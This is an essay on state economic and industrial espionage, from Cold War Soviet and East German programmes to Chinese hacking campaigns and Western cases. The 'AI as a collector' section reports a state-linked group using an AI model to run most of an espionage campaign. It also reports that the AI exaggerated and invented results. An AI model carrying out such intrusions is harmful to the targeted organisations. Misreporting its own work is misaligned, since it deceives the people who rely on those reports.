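Vasily Pchelintsev, who headed the KGB in the Tyumen region that year, called Reed's account rubbish. In The Moscow Times' *KGB Veteran Denies CIA Caused '82 Blast*, he says that the only gas explosion he knew of happened in April, near Tobolsk, because builders had laid a pipe badly in marshy ground. He says the pipe expanded in the heat of the day, then shrank and snapped overnight, setting fire to a second pipe, and that workers repaired both in a day. Another KGB veteran said that the service checked its secret purchases thoroughly. Both men had reputations to defend, as did Reed and Weiss. If Pchelintsev is describing the same explosion, it happened only about three months after Weiss made his proposal, which seems too soon for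 the CIA to have altered the software, the KGB to have stolen it and the Soviets to have installed it.

Weiss also lists the Soviet space shuttle, which he calls "a rejected NASA design", among the operation's results, but American intelligence believed that the Soviets had decided to copy the American orbiter in 1973 or 1974, long before anyone in Washington had heard of Vetrov. The CIA quite likely supplied flawed goods, but how much damage they did is uncertain because the main witnesses helped to plan the operation.

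### East Germany's version

East Germany's security ministry, the Stasi, set up a science and technology sector in 1971. Macrakis (2009), in *Science and the Stasi*, writes that the sector followed the KGB's model and became the largest and most important part of East German foreign intelligence. Three departments divided the collecting, with one covering biology and physics, another computers and military technology, and the third the economy.

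Researchers disagree about how effective the Stasi's collection of foreign technology was. Macrakis, in *Seduced by Secrets*, thinks the Stasi was good at collecting but that East German industry struggled to use the results. *Out of Sight* (2008) uses the career of Gerhardt Ronneberger, one of the Stasi's most capable spies, to challenge even the agency's reputation for collecting. Glitz and Meyersson, however, found measurable gains in productivity.

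### What computer networks changed

A hacker can steal foreign technology from an office at home, whereas every Line X officer had to live in the country he was spying on, under a cover that a single defector could expose. In 1996 *Operations Security*, an American government handbook, already reported that computer intrusion and the interception of communications accounted for most of the economic and industrial information that American companies lost. Interception had become very cheap because companies sent so much of their data by fax, email and computer link.

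Stealing over a network also removes the limit on how much a spy can carry. The researcher accused of taking Samsung's process needed twelve handwritten pages, and Vetrov photographed his documents one at a time. An intruder can copy a whole server, and the owner may not notice for months because the original files are still there. The same people and tools can then be used against another company at little extra cost.

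Hacking also puts the collector in less danger. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Espionage, the Sequel* (2007) quotes the American agency responsible for protecting defence contractors as calling it an "attractive, relatively low-risk option". Governments can expel spies from embassies but can rarely arrest hackers who stay in their own country. Belgian police, by contrast, were able to arrest Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, when he travelled to Belgium in 2018 to meet a GE Aviation engineer he hoped to recruit. An American court later sentenced him to twenty years, but he went home in a prisoner exchange in 2024.

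### The Chinese campaigns

In February 2013 the American security company Mandiant published *APT1*, a report on a hacking group it had followed for years. Mandiant counted at least 141 victims in 20 industries since 2006, 115 of them in the United States. The hackers had taken hundreds of terabytes of data, including product designs, manufacturing procedures, business plans and executives' emails. They took 6.5 terabytes from one organisation in ten months. They kept access to a victim's network for about a year on average, and for nearly five years in one case.

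Mandiant concluded that the group was Unit 61398 of the Chinese army, which worked from a twelve-storey building in Shanghai. Its evidence was circumstantial but fairly strong. The hackers nearly always connected from Shanghai internet addresses, using computers set to simplified Chinese, and the unit recruited people with the right skills in the same part of the city. China's defence ministry replied that hackers routinely use other people's internet addresses, so the addresses proved nothing, and that the Chinese military had never supported hacking.

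Mandiant also pointed out that the victims' industries included four of the seven that China's five-year plan had singled out for growth. The overlap is suggestive, but many large Western technology companies work in those industries. The report could show what left the victims' computers, but not who in China had asked for it.

In May 2014, American prosecutors charged five officers of Unit 61398 with hacking Westinghouse, SolarWorld, US Steel, Allegheny Technologies, Alcoa and a trade union. According to the indictment, the hackers took at least 1.4 gigabytes of data from Westinghouse, equivalent to about 700,000 pages of email and attachments, as well as design specifications for the pipes in its AP1000 nuclear power plant. Prosecutors also alleged that a Chinese state-owned company had hired the unit to build a "secret" database of corporate intelligence, which is some of the most direct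 public evidence of a link between hackers and an industrial customer.

Much of the stolen material was not technology. Some of it, such as information about SolarWorld's costs and legal strategy, concerned negotiations or trade disputes. SolarWorld was then accusing Chinese rivals of selling solar panels below cost. China's foreign ministry said the Americans had fabricated the charges, and China suspended its participation in a joint working group on cyber security. None of the five officers has stood trial.

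In the Cloud Hopper campaign, hackers broke into firms that ran computer systems for other companies, so a single intrusion could give them access to many customers. The accounting firm PwC and the defence company BAE Systems described the campaign in April 2017. In December 2018 American prosecutors charged two Chinese men, Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong, with taking part, and alleged that they worked with the Tianjin office of the Ministry of State Security. The campaign exposed the data of customers in at least twelve countries, in industries from banking to biotechnology. In an earlier campaign, the same group allegedly took hundreds of gigabytes of data from more than 45 American technology companies and government agencies. American officials said the group's activity broke China's 2015 promise not to support commercial hacking. China's foreign ministry again called the charges fabricated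 and accused the United States of large-scale hacking of its own.

These documents describe the collectors in detail but show very little of the rest of the system. Nobody has published a Chinese equivalent of the VPK's lists, with requests, budgets and monthly reports on results. China may have such lists, or its agencies may look for whatever seems useful in the industries the government favours.

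### Lawful channels in Chinese policy

China has also had more opportunities than the Soviet Union to acquire technology openly. In 2007, for example, Westinghouse agreed to build AP1000 reactors in China and to transfer much of the technology to its Chinese partner. The hackers who allegedly stole its pipe designs three years later were apparently after things that the contract did not cover.

China also acquired foreign technology through joint ventures and purchase contracts. For decades, foreign carmakers generally needed a Chinese partner that owned at least half of the venture to build cars in China, a rule that China dropped for passenger cars in 2022. From 2004, China's railway ministry bought high-speed trains from Japanese and European manufacturers that agreed to share designs and teach Chinese engineers. The American government calls such terms forced technology transfer. China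 replies that the companies signed voluntarily, and a Chinese law in force since 2020 forbids officials to compel a transfer.

China's government also recruits scientists who work abroad. Its Thousand Talents Plan, begun in 2008, offered them high salaries and well-equipped laboratories to work in China, full time or for part of the year. Accepting such an offer is normally legal. The Harvard chemist Charles Lieber was convicted in 2021 of lying to American officials about his participation and hiding the income. Prosecutors did not accuse him of passing on secrets.

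Because governments use these lawful channels alongside hacking, rapid progress is poor evidence of espionage. Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes an FBI official who saw signs of espionage when China finished in two or three years something that would normally take ten. But the same article reports that foreign companies had opened more than 700 research centres in China, up from fewer than 50 nine years earlier. We should expect a country that can hire, buy and license on that scale to catch up quickly.

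### AI as a collector

Hacking still needed skilled people to find a way in, look around and decide what was worth taking. In November 2025 the AI developer Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used its model to do most of this work. The company had detected the campaign that September and attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) calls it the first documented case of a largely autonomous espionage campaign run by AI.

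The hackers targeted about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, with people intervening only at a few decision points. The AI also sorted the stolen data and wrote reports on its own progress. The sorting may prove as useful to a spy agency as the break-ins, because the Soviet system had needed a whole technical centre to sort what its collectors brought in. But the AI also exaggerated its findings and invented some results, so the hackers had to check its work.

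Anthropic published little of the technical evidence for its attribution, so its claim is harder to assess than Mandiant's. China's general position is that it opposes hacking and does not sponsor it. Woodward and Rogoyski are also wary of AI developers' announcements about dangerous cyber abilities, which can also serve as advertising. They accept this case, however, and note that the tools involved were unsophisticated. What was new was the number of operations the AI could coordinate.

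The models have improved much since then. In March 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported that no public model could complete its simulated attack on a company, although the best got more than halfway and an attempt cost only about £65. By July the strongest American models were completing a different simulated attack, one that would take a human expert about twenty hours, in six or seven attempts out of ten. Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, completed it in one attempt out of ten. Real companies may have better defences than the simulated one, and an alert defender can often detect current models' activity. Still, a government that once needed hundreds of trained officers abroad can now try many more targets with far fewer people.

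## Whether all major powers do it, and in the same way

In January 1996 Claude Silberzahn, who had run France's foreign intelligence service, the DGSE, until 1993, told German television that "all secret services of the big democracies undertake economic espionage". *France spied on commercial rivals* (Karacs, 1996) reports that he also admitted passing foreign companies' secrets to French ones.

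People who say that everyone does it may mean that every major power spies on foreign companies, that every major power passes what it learns to its own companies, or that they all do this on a similar scale. These claims need separate evidence. The American government, for example, admits spying on foreign companies but denies passing what it learns to American ones.

The evidence also varies in quality. Some former spy chiefs have admitted what their services did, and courts have convicted some thieves. Leaked documents usually show what an agency wanted or was able to do, but not who used the results. Many other cases are only allegations, often from anonymous officials.

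### France

France is the clearest case among the democracies because two former heads of its intelligence service have admitted to industrial espionage. Pierre Marion, who ran the service in 1981 and 1982, called it essential for keeping up with foreign commerce and technology. Nolan's *French Espionage* quotes his reason for including the United States among the targets: "while we are allies in defense matters, we are also economic competitors". Silberzahn, the other former head, said that the state owned companies in France and had for decades rightly used its intelligence service to supply them with information.

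A 21-page list of French intelligence targets from 1990 reached the press in 1993. Doyle got it from a member of Congress, who had got it from the CIA, and reported on it in *French spies shop for trade secrets* (1993). French agents were to gather information on the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter, on American research into high-definition television, and on Wall Street banks' plans to invest in Europe. Carla Hills, then the chief US trade negotiator, was a priority target. The part that Nolan reproduces lists General Dynamics' Atlas rockets as a top priority and describes them as competitors to Europe's Ariane. Other items, such as missile defence, were military.

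French officials did not dispute that the list was genuine, but called it old news. They said that Silberzahn and the head of the CIA had agreed in January 1990 to stop spying on each other. According to Doyle, that agreement broke down when the Americans caught two French officials working undercover at Bell Textron, the Texas company that was developing the Osprey. The French embassy said in June 1993 that the two governments had settled the matter years before. *French Riled by US Claims Of Industrial Espionage*, in The Christian Science Monitor, reported that French officials said privately that industrial countries all spied on one another and that the United States was picking on France because it was an easy target.

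The list shows what France wanted but not whether France got it. Hughes Aircraft, which had just lost a $258 million satellite contract to French competitors, pulled out of that year's Paris Air Show after the CIA told the company it was a target. Boeing was also on the list, but its vice president, John Hayden, told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence in August 1993 that he rated the worldwide threat to American industry at about two out of ten (*Economic Intelligence*, 1994).

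One of the best-known allegations about French spying is that the DGSE intercepted data from test flights of the Boeing 747-400 and gave it to Airbus. Karacs reports this as fact, but Boeing's security director told the senators that he had asked the American intelligence agencies whether it was true and that they weren't sure.

Prosecutors did win a case against Marc Goldberg, a French engineer at Renaissance Software, a small California company. In July 1990, shortly before he was due to leave, he came in on a Sunday and copied the company's source code. The company's president had set up monitoring the day before, and police arrested Goldberg at the airport that night. He pleaded guilty to two felonies. He had come to America under a French programme that let graduates work abroad instead of doing military service, and Nolan says that the French government paid him throughout and required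 monthly reports on his employer's technology. The French consulate said the government had nothing to do with the theft. The evidence that anyone in the French government asked him to steal the code is circumstantial.

### Japan and Israel

The main Japanese case is against a company, Hitachi. In 1981 it acquired some of IBM's confidential workbooks on a new mainframe computer and asked an American consultant to help it get the rest. The consultant, a former IBM employee, told IBM. The FBI then had undercover agents pose as dealers in stolen computer secrets, and Hitachi paid them about $600,000. Prosecutors announced charges in June 1982, and Hitachi pleaded guilty the following February and paid a $10,000 fine. Many people in Japan thought the FBI had set a trap for the company.

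The case proves that Hitachi committed industrial espionage, but not that Japan committed economic espionage. The American government handbook *Operations Security* argues that the distinction matters less in Japan. According to the handbook, the state had a very small intelligence service and left most of the collecting to companies, which coordinated it with the Ministry of International Trade and Industry. If so, the state didn't need to pass the results on to companies, which already had them. But the handbook offers little evidence that the ministry directed any particular theft.

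Israel has admitted spying on the United States, but mainly for military secrets. Jonathan Pollard, an American naval intelligence analyst, sold classified documents to LAKAM, an office of the Israeli defence ministry that collected scientific intelligence. After his arrest in 1985, Israel apologised, called the operation unauthorised and closed the office. It did not acknowledge until 1998 that he had been its agent, and it says it has not spied in the United States since his arrest.

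A less famous case is closer to industrial espionage. In 1986, Recon/Optical, an Illinois company developing an airborne camera for Israel, caught Israeli air force officers removing boxes of its documents. The company accused them of giving its designs to an Israeli competitor, and arbitrators later ordered Israel to pay the company $3 million.

### The United States

In February 1995 France asked five Americans to leave, including the CIA's station chief in Paris. Washington called the spying accusations "unwarranted", according to the BBC Ceefax bulletin *US denies French spying claims* (1995). But the Los Angeles Times article *Downplayed by CIA, Paris Incident Has Wide Impact* (1995) cites American officials saying privately that the CIA had suspended nearly all its operations in France as a result. The officers had reportedly been trying to learn how strong France's position was in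 trade talks on television and telecommunications. France wanted to limit imports of American programmes, so the newspaper described the CIA as in effect spying for Hollywood.

However, the target was the French government, and the intelligence was meant for the American government. American studios would have gained from a better trade deal without seeing any of the intelligence. Most of the American cases follow this pattern.

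Europeans also worried about ECHELON, a network that the United States ran with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand to intercept phone calls, faxes and emails. A European Parliament committee investigated it. According to European Sources Online's summary of a draft of the committee's report, members had no doubt that the network existed and picked up European companies' communications, but they could not establish that anyone passed the information to American firms. The European Parliament (2001) adopted a resolution on ECHELON by 367 votes to 159.

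Two lost contracts came up repeatedly. Airbus lost a large order from Saudi Arabia, and the French company Thomson-CSF lost a radar contract in Brazil, both to American competitors. Telepolis' *Germany, UK breaching human rights with NSA spy link-up* points out that all the detailed accounts of such losses first appeared in American newspapers, when the Clinton administration wanted to show that it was helping business. The stories stopped once Europeans began to complain.

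James Woolsey, who ran the CIA from 1993 to 1995, confirmed in 2000 that the United States had spied on European companies. Woolsey (2000), in *Intelligence Gathering and Democracies*, said the reasons were to see whether they were breaking sanctions, selling goods that could help to make weapons of mass destruction, or paying bribes. In both the Saudi and the Brazilian case, he said, the subject was bribery. American officials told the government awarding the contract that they knew about the bribes, but they did not tell the American bidder. Sometimes an American company then won all or part of the contract without knowing why.

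In September 2013 Brazilian television reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had targeted the network of Petrobras, Brazil's state-controlled oil company. The report drew on documents that Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had leaked that year. The documents did not show what the agency took or why. President Dilma Rousseff said that, if the report was true, the motive was economic. The American director of national intelligence replied that his agencies collected economic information to warn of financial crises and understand other countries' policies, but did not steal trade secrets for American companies.

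The Huawei documents, which *The New York Times* and *Der Spiegel* published in March 2014, showed that the NSA had broken into the Chinese telecommunications company's servers, read its executives' emails and copied source code for some of its products. The agency wanted to find out whether Huawei worked with the Chinese army, and to use Huawei's equipment to spy on the countries that bought it. Again, nothing in the documents showed the agency giving the code to any of Huawei's American competitors.

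In 2015 WikiLeaks published documents on American spying in France. According to SecurityWeek, the newspaper *Libération* said the NSA had spied on about 100 French companies, including nearly all of the largest on the stock exchange. One document, from 2012, was a request for information on French bids for foreign projects worth $200 million or more. The request goes well beyond bribery, and the intended readers included the Commerce Department, which promotes American exports. The document is the best evidence against the American account, though it doesn't show that any company received any of the information.

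There is less evidence about other countries. British law has allowed the intelligence services to work for the country's "economic well-being" since 1994, but does not specify whether they may help particular companies. *Operations Security* reports an allegation that German intelligence built a secret facility near Frankfurt to break into foreign databases. It also reports that an American court found that a South Korean company had stolen General Electric's method of making synthetic diamonds, though there was no proof that the South Korean government was involved.

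| Country | Best evidence of spying on foreign companies | Best evidence of passing the results to its own |
|---|---|---|
| France | Admission | Admission |
| Soviet Union | Leaked documents | Leaked documents |
| Israel | Arbitrators' award | Allegation |
| United States | Admission | Allegation, which it denies |
| China | American conviction of an intelligence officer | Allegation, which it denies |
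| Japan | Allegation (a court case proves only Hitachi's theft) | Allegation |
| Germany | Allegation | Allegation |

Most major powers therefore probably spy on foreign companies. It is much less clear that they all pass what they learn to their own companies, and France may be unusual only in that its retired spies have spoken more openly.

### Spying for security and spying for companies

American officials regard spying for national security as normal and spying for companies as theft. Robert Gates, Woolsey's predecessor at the CIA, told senators that his officers would spy for their country but not for General Motors. The Obama administration's *Directive on Signals Intelligence Activities* (2014) made this distinction official policy for the interception of communications. Agencies may collect foreign trade secrets only to protect the national security of the United States or its allies,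 not to give American companies a competitive advantage. A footnote adds that some economic purposes don't count as competitive advantage, such as detecting trade violations or a foreign government's influence over a company. President Biden repeated the ban in his executive order *Enhancing Safeguards for United States Signals Intelligence Activities* (2022).

This distinction has some merit. If the NSA reads Huawei's email to learn about the Chinese army, Huawei can still sell the same products at the same prices, but a competitor with Huawei's source code could take its customers.

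The obvious objection is that a country whose companies are already ahead gives up little by following the rule. Woolsey more or less conceded this in a newspaper essay, where he wrote that "most European technology just isn't worth our stealing" (reposted in full in McCullagh 2000, *Ex-CIA chief on Echelon*). When the United States was behind, Alexander Hamilton wanted to pay for foreign secrets. When it feared falling behind again, some politicians doubted the rule. At the 1993 hearing, Dennis DeConcini, the Senate committee's chairman, asked why the United States should put itself at a disadvantage if other countries were helping their companies.

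The American government nevertheless kept the rule through years of anxiety about Japanese competition, so it can't be only a rule for countries that are comfortably ahead. The government also had practical reasons for it. Senator Howard Metzenbaum asked which American carmaker or steel company would get the secrets, and whether the others would get them too. Mark Lowenthal of the Congressional Research Service asked whether Ford, with its British subsidiary, or General Motors, with its Japanese and European partners, was really an American company. France had a simpler choice because the state owned some of the companies it wanted to help. How a country organises its industry may explain its spying at least as well as its principles do.

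Spying for security is also often hard to tell from spying for commerce. The same navigation software can guide a missile or a delivery van. The American security company FireEye, which tracks Chinese hackers, admitted in *Redline Drawn* (2016) that it often could not tell whether they had stolen something for military or economic reasons without seeing how they used it. American policy has the same problem. The 2014 directive's ban does not clearly stop an agency from stealing a foreign radar design for national security and showing it to the American company that builds the air force's radars, which would probably help that company sell radars abroad.

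Governments can also define security broadly. A government that thinks national security depends on a domestic chip industry could sincerely argue that stealing a chip recipe protects the nation. The United States would reject that argument from China, but its own export controls on chips rest on the belief that chips matter for security.

### The 2015 pledge

China officially denies stealing commercial secrets. When Mandiant accused the Chinese army of hacking in February 2013, foreign ministry spokesperson Hong Lei said, "Making unfounded accusations based on preliminary results is both irresponsible and unprofessional". That May, his colleague Hua Chunying responded to similar charges from the Pentagon by saying, "We are firmly opposed to any groundless accusations and speculations". After Snowden's leaks, Chinese officials and newspapers also accused the United States of hypocrisy. President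 Xi Jinping told *The Wall Street Journal* in September 2015 that his government "does not engage in theft of commercial secrets in any form".

Days later, on a visit to Washington, Xi publicly accepted the American distinction. He and President Obama each promised that their governments would not hack to steal intellectual property for the commercial benefit of their companies, or knowingly help anyone else do so. Obama had said the week before that he was preparing measures that would seriously strain relations if China did not change its behaviour, and newspapers expected sanctions. That November the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, declared in Antalya that "no country should conduct or support" the use of information and communications technology to steal intellectual property for commercial advantage.

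The pledge covered hacking but not bribing an engineer, and it left both countries free to hack companies for national security. It also had no inspectors and no agreed penalty for breaking it.

Chinese hacking fell sharply around this time. FireEye, which had bought Mandiant, reviewed 72 groups that it believed worked in China or for Chinese interests, and found 262 successful break-ins between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them at American organisations. More than 70 break-ins were active in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that American security executives and government advisers thought China was keeping its promise.

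These numbers don't measure commercial theft directly. FireEye counted break-ins at public organisations as well as companies, regardless of the hackers' aim, and it could see only some of them. The monthly figures count every break-in under way that month, so one that lasted a year is counted twelve times. Lawfare noted that the same report listed Chinese groups still breaking into American high-technology companies after the pledge. Thirteen groups were active against companies in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016.

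The pledge also can't have started the decline, which began in mid-2014, more than a year earlier. Some American officials credited the May 2014 charges against five Chinese army officers. John Carlin, who oversaw the Justice Department's work on economic espionage, pointed to that case in MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks*. The timing fits, although Carlin had an interest in crediting his own department's case.

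FireEye thought public exposure and Xi's reforms had also contributed to the fall. Xi was bringing the army's hackers under central control and stopping officials from using state resources for private business, which may have included hacking for pay. But hacking was still at its peak fourteen months after Mandiant exposed the army's Unit 61398, and the main military reorganisation came at the end of 2015, after most of the fall. The hackers may also have become better at hiding. FireEye described the remaining threat as smaller but more focused.

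The charges and Xi's campaign against corruption therefore seem the most likely causes of the initial fall. The pledge and the threat of sanctions may have kept the numbers low for a while after.

The improvement didn't last. The security company CrowdStrike reported attempts on American technology and drug companies within weeks of the pledge, though a few could have been operations already under way. By November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, was saying China had clearly gone beyond the agreement. The Cloud Hopper charges followed a month later, and China denied them. By then the two countries were in a trade war, so China had less reason to protect the relationship and the United States had less reason to keep quiet about hacking. Neither government formally withdrew from the pledge.

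### Why the public record is lopsided

Most public evidence about technology theft comes from American courts, American officials and a few large leaks. American companies have much worth stealing and American prosecutors publish long indictments, so a foreigner who steals from IBM may end up in an American court. An NSA officer who breaks into Huawei will not, and Chinese courts are unlikely to publish the evidence against a Chinese officer who stole from an American company.

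Leaks are just as uneven. The public knows about the NSA's work because of Snowden, and about the Soviet lists because of Vetrov. Nobody has leaked comparable files from today's Chinese, Russian or Israeli services. We can infer very little about whether a country steals from the lack of such files.

Many companies also keep quiet about thefts, because they are embarrassed or don't want to lose business in the country responsible. A consultant at the 1993 hearing described an American company whose product a large Asian country was copying almost exactly. Because the company had a good position in that country's market, it hoped Washington would do very little.

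The cases that do become public get repeated. Lowenthal told the senators that most stories about economic espionage were the same three or four, an effect that intelligence analysts call "echo". Three years later, *Operations Security* made the same complaint about the press in nearly the same words, then retold several well-known cases with some errors. It names Toshiba instead of Mitsubishi Electric as the other company in the IBM affair. It also describes Honeywell's dispute with Japanese camera makers over autofocus as industrial espionage, although the damages were for infringing patents, which are public.

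Boeing's security director complained that American agencies kept warning him about France and told him almost nothing about other countries. France may have been stealing more than other countries, or the FBI may just have caught its agents more often. The former head of a European intelligence service told Doyle that Germany, Britain and Sweden, in that order, had the most effective commercial spies, and that few people knew about them because they rarely got caught. He gave no evidence, but nobody could disprove his claim from the public record. Comparisons of scale between countries are therefore mostly guesswork, including the common claim that China steals far more than anyone else. That claim may well be true, given the number and size of the campaigns that investigators have traced to China, but nobody has counted other countries' thefts nearly as carefully.

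## Why a stolen secret is often not enough

Even a complete count of thefts would not show how much the thieves gained, because some thieves, like the Philadelphians with their English spinning mule, never get the technology to work. Those who do often need much longer than the theft itself took. Suppose a chipmaker obtains a rival's recipe. Its engineers have to understand it, including settings for machines they may never have used. They have to check that it is genuine and current, because the rival may have abandoned it, or planted it, as Gus Weiss proposed doing with the items on the Soviet shopping list. They need the same machines and chemicals or good substitutes, and a substitute at one step may spoil another. Then they have to train people to run the production line and to diagnose the fault when half the chips fail. By the time the line works, the rival may be selling a better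 chip, and the company must either steal again or learn to make its own improvements.

### Know-how and the ability to learn

*Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* (Goodman, 1979) defines technology as the know-how required to design, build, maintain and use a product. Someone who steals the product gets the technology only if the product reveals that know-how, and much of it may be tacit. Michael Polanyi made the idea of tacit knowledge famous in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), where he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". His example was that we can pick out a familiar face among a thousand but usually can't say how.

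The sociologist Harry Collins found the same thing in laboratories. In *The TEA Set* (1974), he followed British scientists trying to build a new kind of gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. Nobody succeeded using written sources alone. Everyone who succeeded had been in contact with someone who had already built one, and a go-between who had only read about the laser was no help. Certain wires had to be short, for example. A scientist who copied a working laser could get this right by accident, but someone working from an article had no reason to worry about the length of the wires.

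Tacit knowledge can be written down. Once somebody realised that the wires mattered, anyone could record it, and Samsung's 600-step recipe was largely an attempt to set down what its engineers had learned. But a document seldom covers everything, and the people writing it tend to leave out what every colleague already knows.

How much a thief can learn also depends on what the thief already knows. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal (1990) used the term "absorptive capacity" for a company's ability to recognise the value of outside information, assimilate it and use it commercially. They argued that this ability comes mostly from related knowledge the company already has, so its own research both produces inventions and helps it understand other people's.

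When Soviet designers copied the American B-29 bomber after the Second World War, the engine was one of the easier parts. Soviet factories had spent years building engines under licence from Wright, the American maker of the B-29's engines, and had a suitable engine of their own. They had no such experience with the computers that aimed the bomber's guns by remote control, which were among the hardest parts to copy.

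### The bomber that Stalin copied

The Soviet Union got the B-29 without a spy. In July 1944 a bomber damaged in a raid on Japanese-held Manchuria landed at Vladivostok, and three more followed, one of which crashed. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009), the Soviets secretly let the crews leave through Iran but kept the aircraft. The United States had ignored a Soviet request for 120 B-29s.

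In June 1945 Stalin ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev to copy the B-29 bomber within two years. Tupolev's own design for a large bomber was behind schedule and lacked essential navigation and bombing equipment. His team had three B-29s. They took one apart, kept another as a reference and flew the third to gather data and train crews. CBS News reports that the team measured and photographed about 105,000 parts and made 40,000 detailed drawings, and that 900 factories and research institutes took part.

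Stalin insisted on an exact copy of the B-29, because a change to one part would force changes to others. This was impossible because Soviet mills rolled aluminium in metric thicknesses, so engineers had to decide for every part whether a slightly thicker or thinner sheet would be strong enough without making the aircraft too heavy. They kept the total weight within one percent of the target. Chemists had to work out the composition of the plastics, synthetic fabrics and lubricants. Soviet engineers could not make some parts at first, and Ingenium's *An American in Moscow* mentions that in 1946 the Soviet government tried to buy B-29 wheels, tyres and brakes. Stalin eventually allowed some substitutions, including Soviet engines and larger guns.

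The copy, called the Tu-4, first flew on 19 May 1947, just under two years after Stalin's order and more than four and a half years after the B-29's first flight. By 1950 the Soviet air force had more than 270 of them. Because Tupolev had complete B-29s, he knew the design would fly, and he could compare any Soviet part that failed with one that worked. But he still needed an industry capable of making the parts. The Tu-4 cost more than any earlier Soviet aviation project, and thousands of workers had to learn new skills while working twelve to fourteen hours a day. Tupolev had already been a prisoner of Stalin's secret police, and its chief, Beria, was watching the project, which presumably added to the pressure to meet the deadline.

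The Tu-4, the Soviet copy of the B-29, was also becoming outdated by the time it was useful. On 18 October 1951 a Tu-4 made the first Soviet airdrop of an atomic bomb. Five days later, Soviet-built jet fighters shot down or damaged so many B-29s over Korea that the Americans soon stopped using them there by day.

Air & Space Forces Magazine considers the Tu-4's effect on Soviet industry more important than anything the bomber did, because building it forced suppliers of everything from radar to plastics to modernise. That seems right, but the magazine's claim that the Soviet Union would otherwise have waited many years for a way to deliver its atomic bombs is less certain, since Tupolev would presumably have kept working on his own bomber.

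### The computers that copied IBM

In 1964 the American company IBM announced the System/360, a family of large and small computers that could run the same programs. The Soviet bloc decided to copy it. According to Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, a Soviet official leaked the plan about ten years earlier, but the official history dates the decision to December 1969. The Soviets called their family Ryad, meaning "series", and shared the work with their East European allies.

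The idea was sensible. The Soviets' own family of computers, the Ural-10, was hard to program, and Goodman doubts that they ever built more than 1,000. IBM had built more than 35,000 System/360 machines by 1970. A compatible computer could also run programs that had cost IBM and its customers billions of dollars to write. Much of the software and documentation was openly available, and the Soviets and East Germans secretly acquired some of the machines.

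The machines were less useful than the captured bombers had been. The CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* (1973) judged that inspecting one probably saved time in making a prototype but did nothing to speed the move from the laboratory to mass production. Building 3,000 of the smaller Ryads a year would have taken 50 to 60 million integrated circuits, more than the entire Soviet output of 1972, and the armed forces had first claim on the good ones. It would also have taken 10,000 magnetic disk units, and the Soviet Union made almost none.

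Soviet engineers therefore built computers that obeyed the same instructions as IBM's but used different circuits. Like the metric aluminium, this caused trouble everywhere. IBM's microcode, the lowest level of programming, was practically useless on Soviet circuits because it depended on the timing of IBM's. The Soviets seem to have tried it anyway in an early model, the ES-1020, and within two months the first batch went back to the factory for redesign. Western experts judged that the bloc took about as long to copy IBM's operating systems as IBM had taken to write them, according to the CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers* (1980).

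The same CIA report gives an example of what a reader of foreign literature can miss. Western engineers had written a great deal about the advantages of circuit boards with many layers, and the Soviets used twelve layers in the ES-1050, one of their larger models. American designers typically used no more than four for similar circuits, because they had found that boards with more layers too often came out faulty. The Soviets had apparently read about the advantages but missed that the enthusiasm had since faded.

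East Germany did much better. Its engineers took IBM's equipment apart and analysed it piece by piece, which took at least 7,000 person-years of scientific and engineering work, according to the CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computers* (1977). Their computer, the ES-1040, was reliable and ran an unmodified IBM operating system. The CIA thought the engineers' close links with West German manufacturers explained much of the difference.

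Ryad production began in late 1972, and the CIA described it as about three years behind schedule and nearly ten years behind comparable Western production. From 1971 to 1975 the bloc built about 1,700 Ryads, only 10 to 15 percent of what planners had expected. In 1973 a medium-sized model cost $1.24 million at the official exchange rate, about five times as much as its IBM counterpart.

IBM had introduced the System/370 in 1970, before the first Ryad went into production. The bloc had by then committed its factories, software and training to IBM's design, so it set out to copy the new family too and completed the first prototypes in 1976. In 1980 the CIA estimated that the bloc had been about seven years behind in the mid-1970s. It forecast that in the late 1980s the bloc would be using computers comparable to Western models of the early 1970s, which would roughly double the gap. IBM was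 also moving more of its operating system into secret microcode, so the CIA expected that the bloc would have to spy on IBM itself just to stay compatible.

Copying also took people and money from other work. Moscow pressed its allies to put less effort into their own computers, but the Poles in particular preferred their ODRA machines, which they built under a British licence. Many young programmers spent their time translating IBM's software, which hurt morale. The political scientist Robert Farley writes in *Industrial Espionage* that espionage competes with domestic research and that Soviet acquisitions often led to technical dead ends.

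This is easy to exaggerate, though. Ryads made up only 17 percent of Soviet computer production by value in 1975, and work on military and scientific computers continued. Goodman thought the bloc had greatly improved its abilities by its own past standards. He also pointed out that Japanese companies had copied IBM's design more successfully than anyone. Copying IBM was therefore not a mistake in itself, but Japanese companies had better components and had to satisfy customers who could buy from someone else, while Soviet customers had to make do. At an agricultural institute in Uzbekistan, an ES-1020 stood for three years in a room without air conditioning, where it kept overheating and worked three hours a day instead of the planned fifteen.

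### Has copying become harder?

Political scientists have often assumed that countries which are behind can catch up cheaply by using what the leaders have already worked out. Gilli and Gilli (2018) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that this is no longer true of advanced weapons. Germany put its first battleship comparable to Britain's revolutionary *Dreadnought* into service in 1909, about three years after the British. China, by contrast, struggled to match American stealth fighters despite years of hacking and reverse engineering. Its J-20 entered service in 2017, 12 years after the American F-22.

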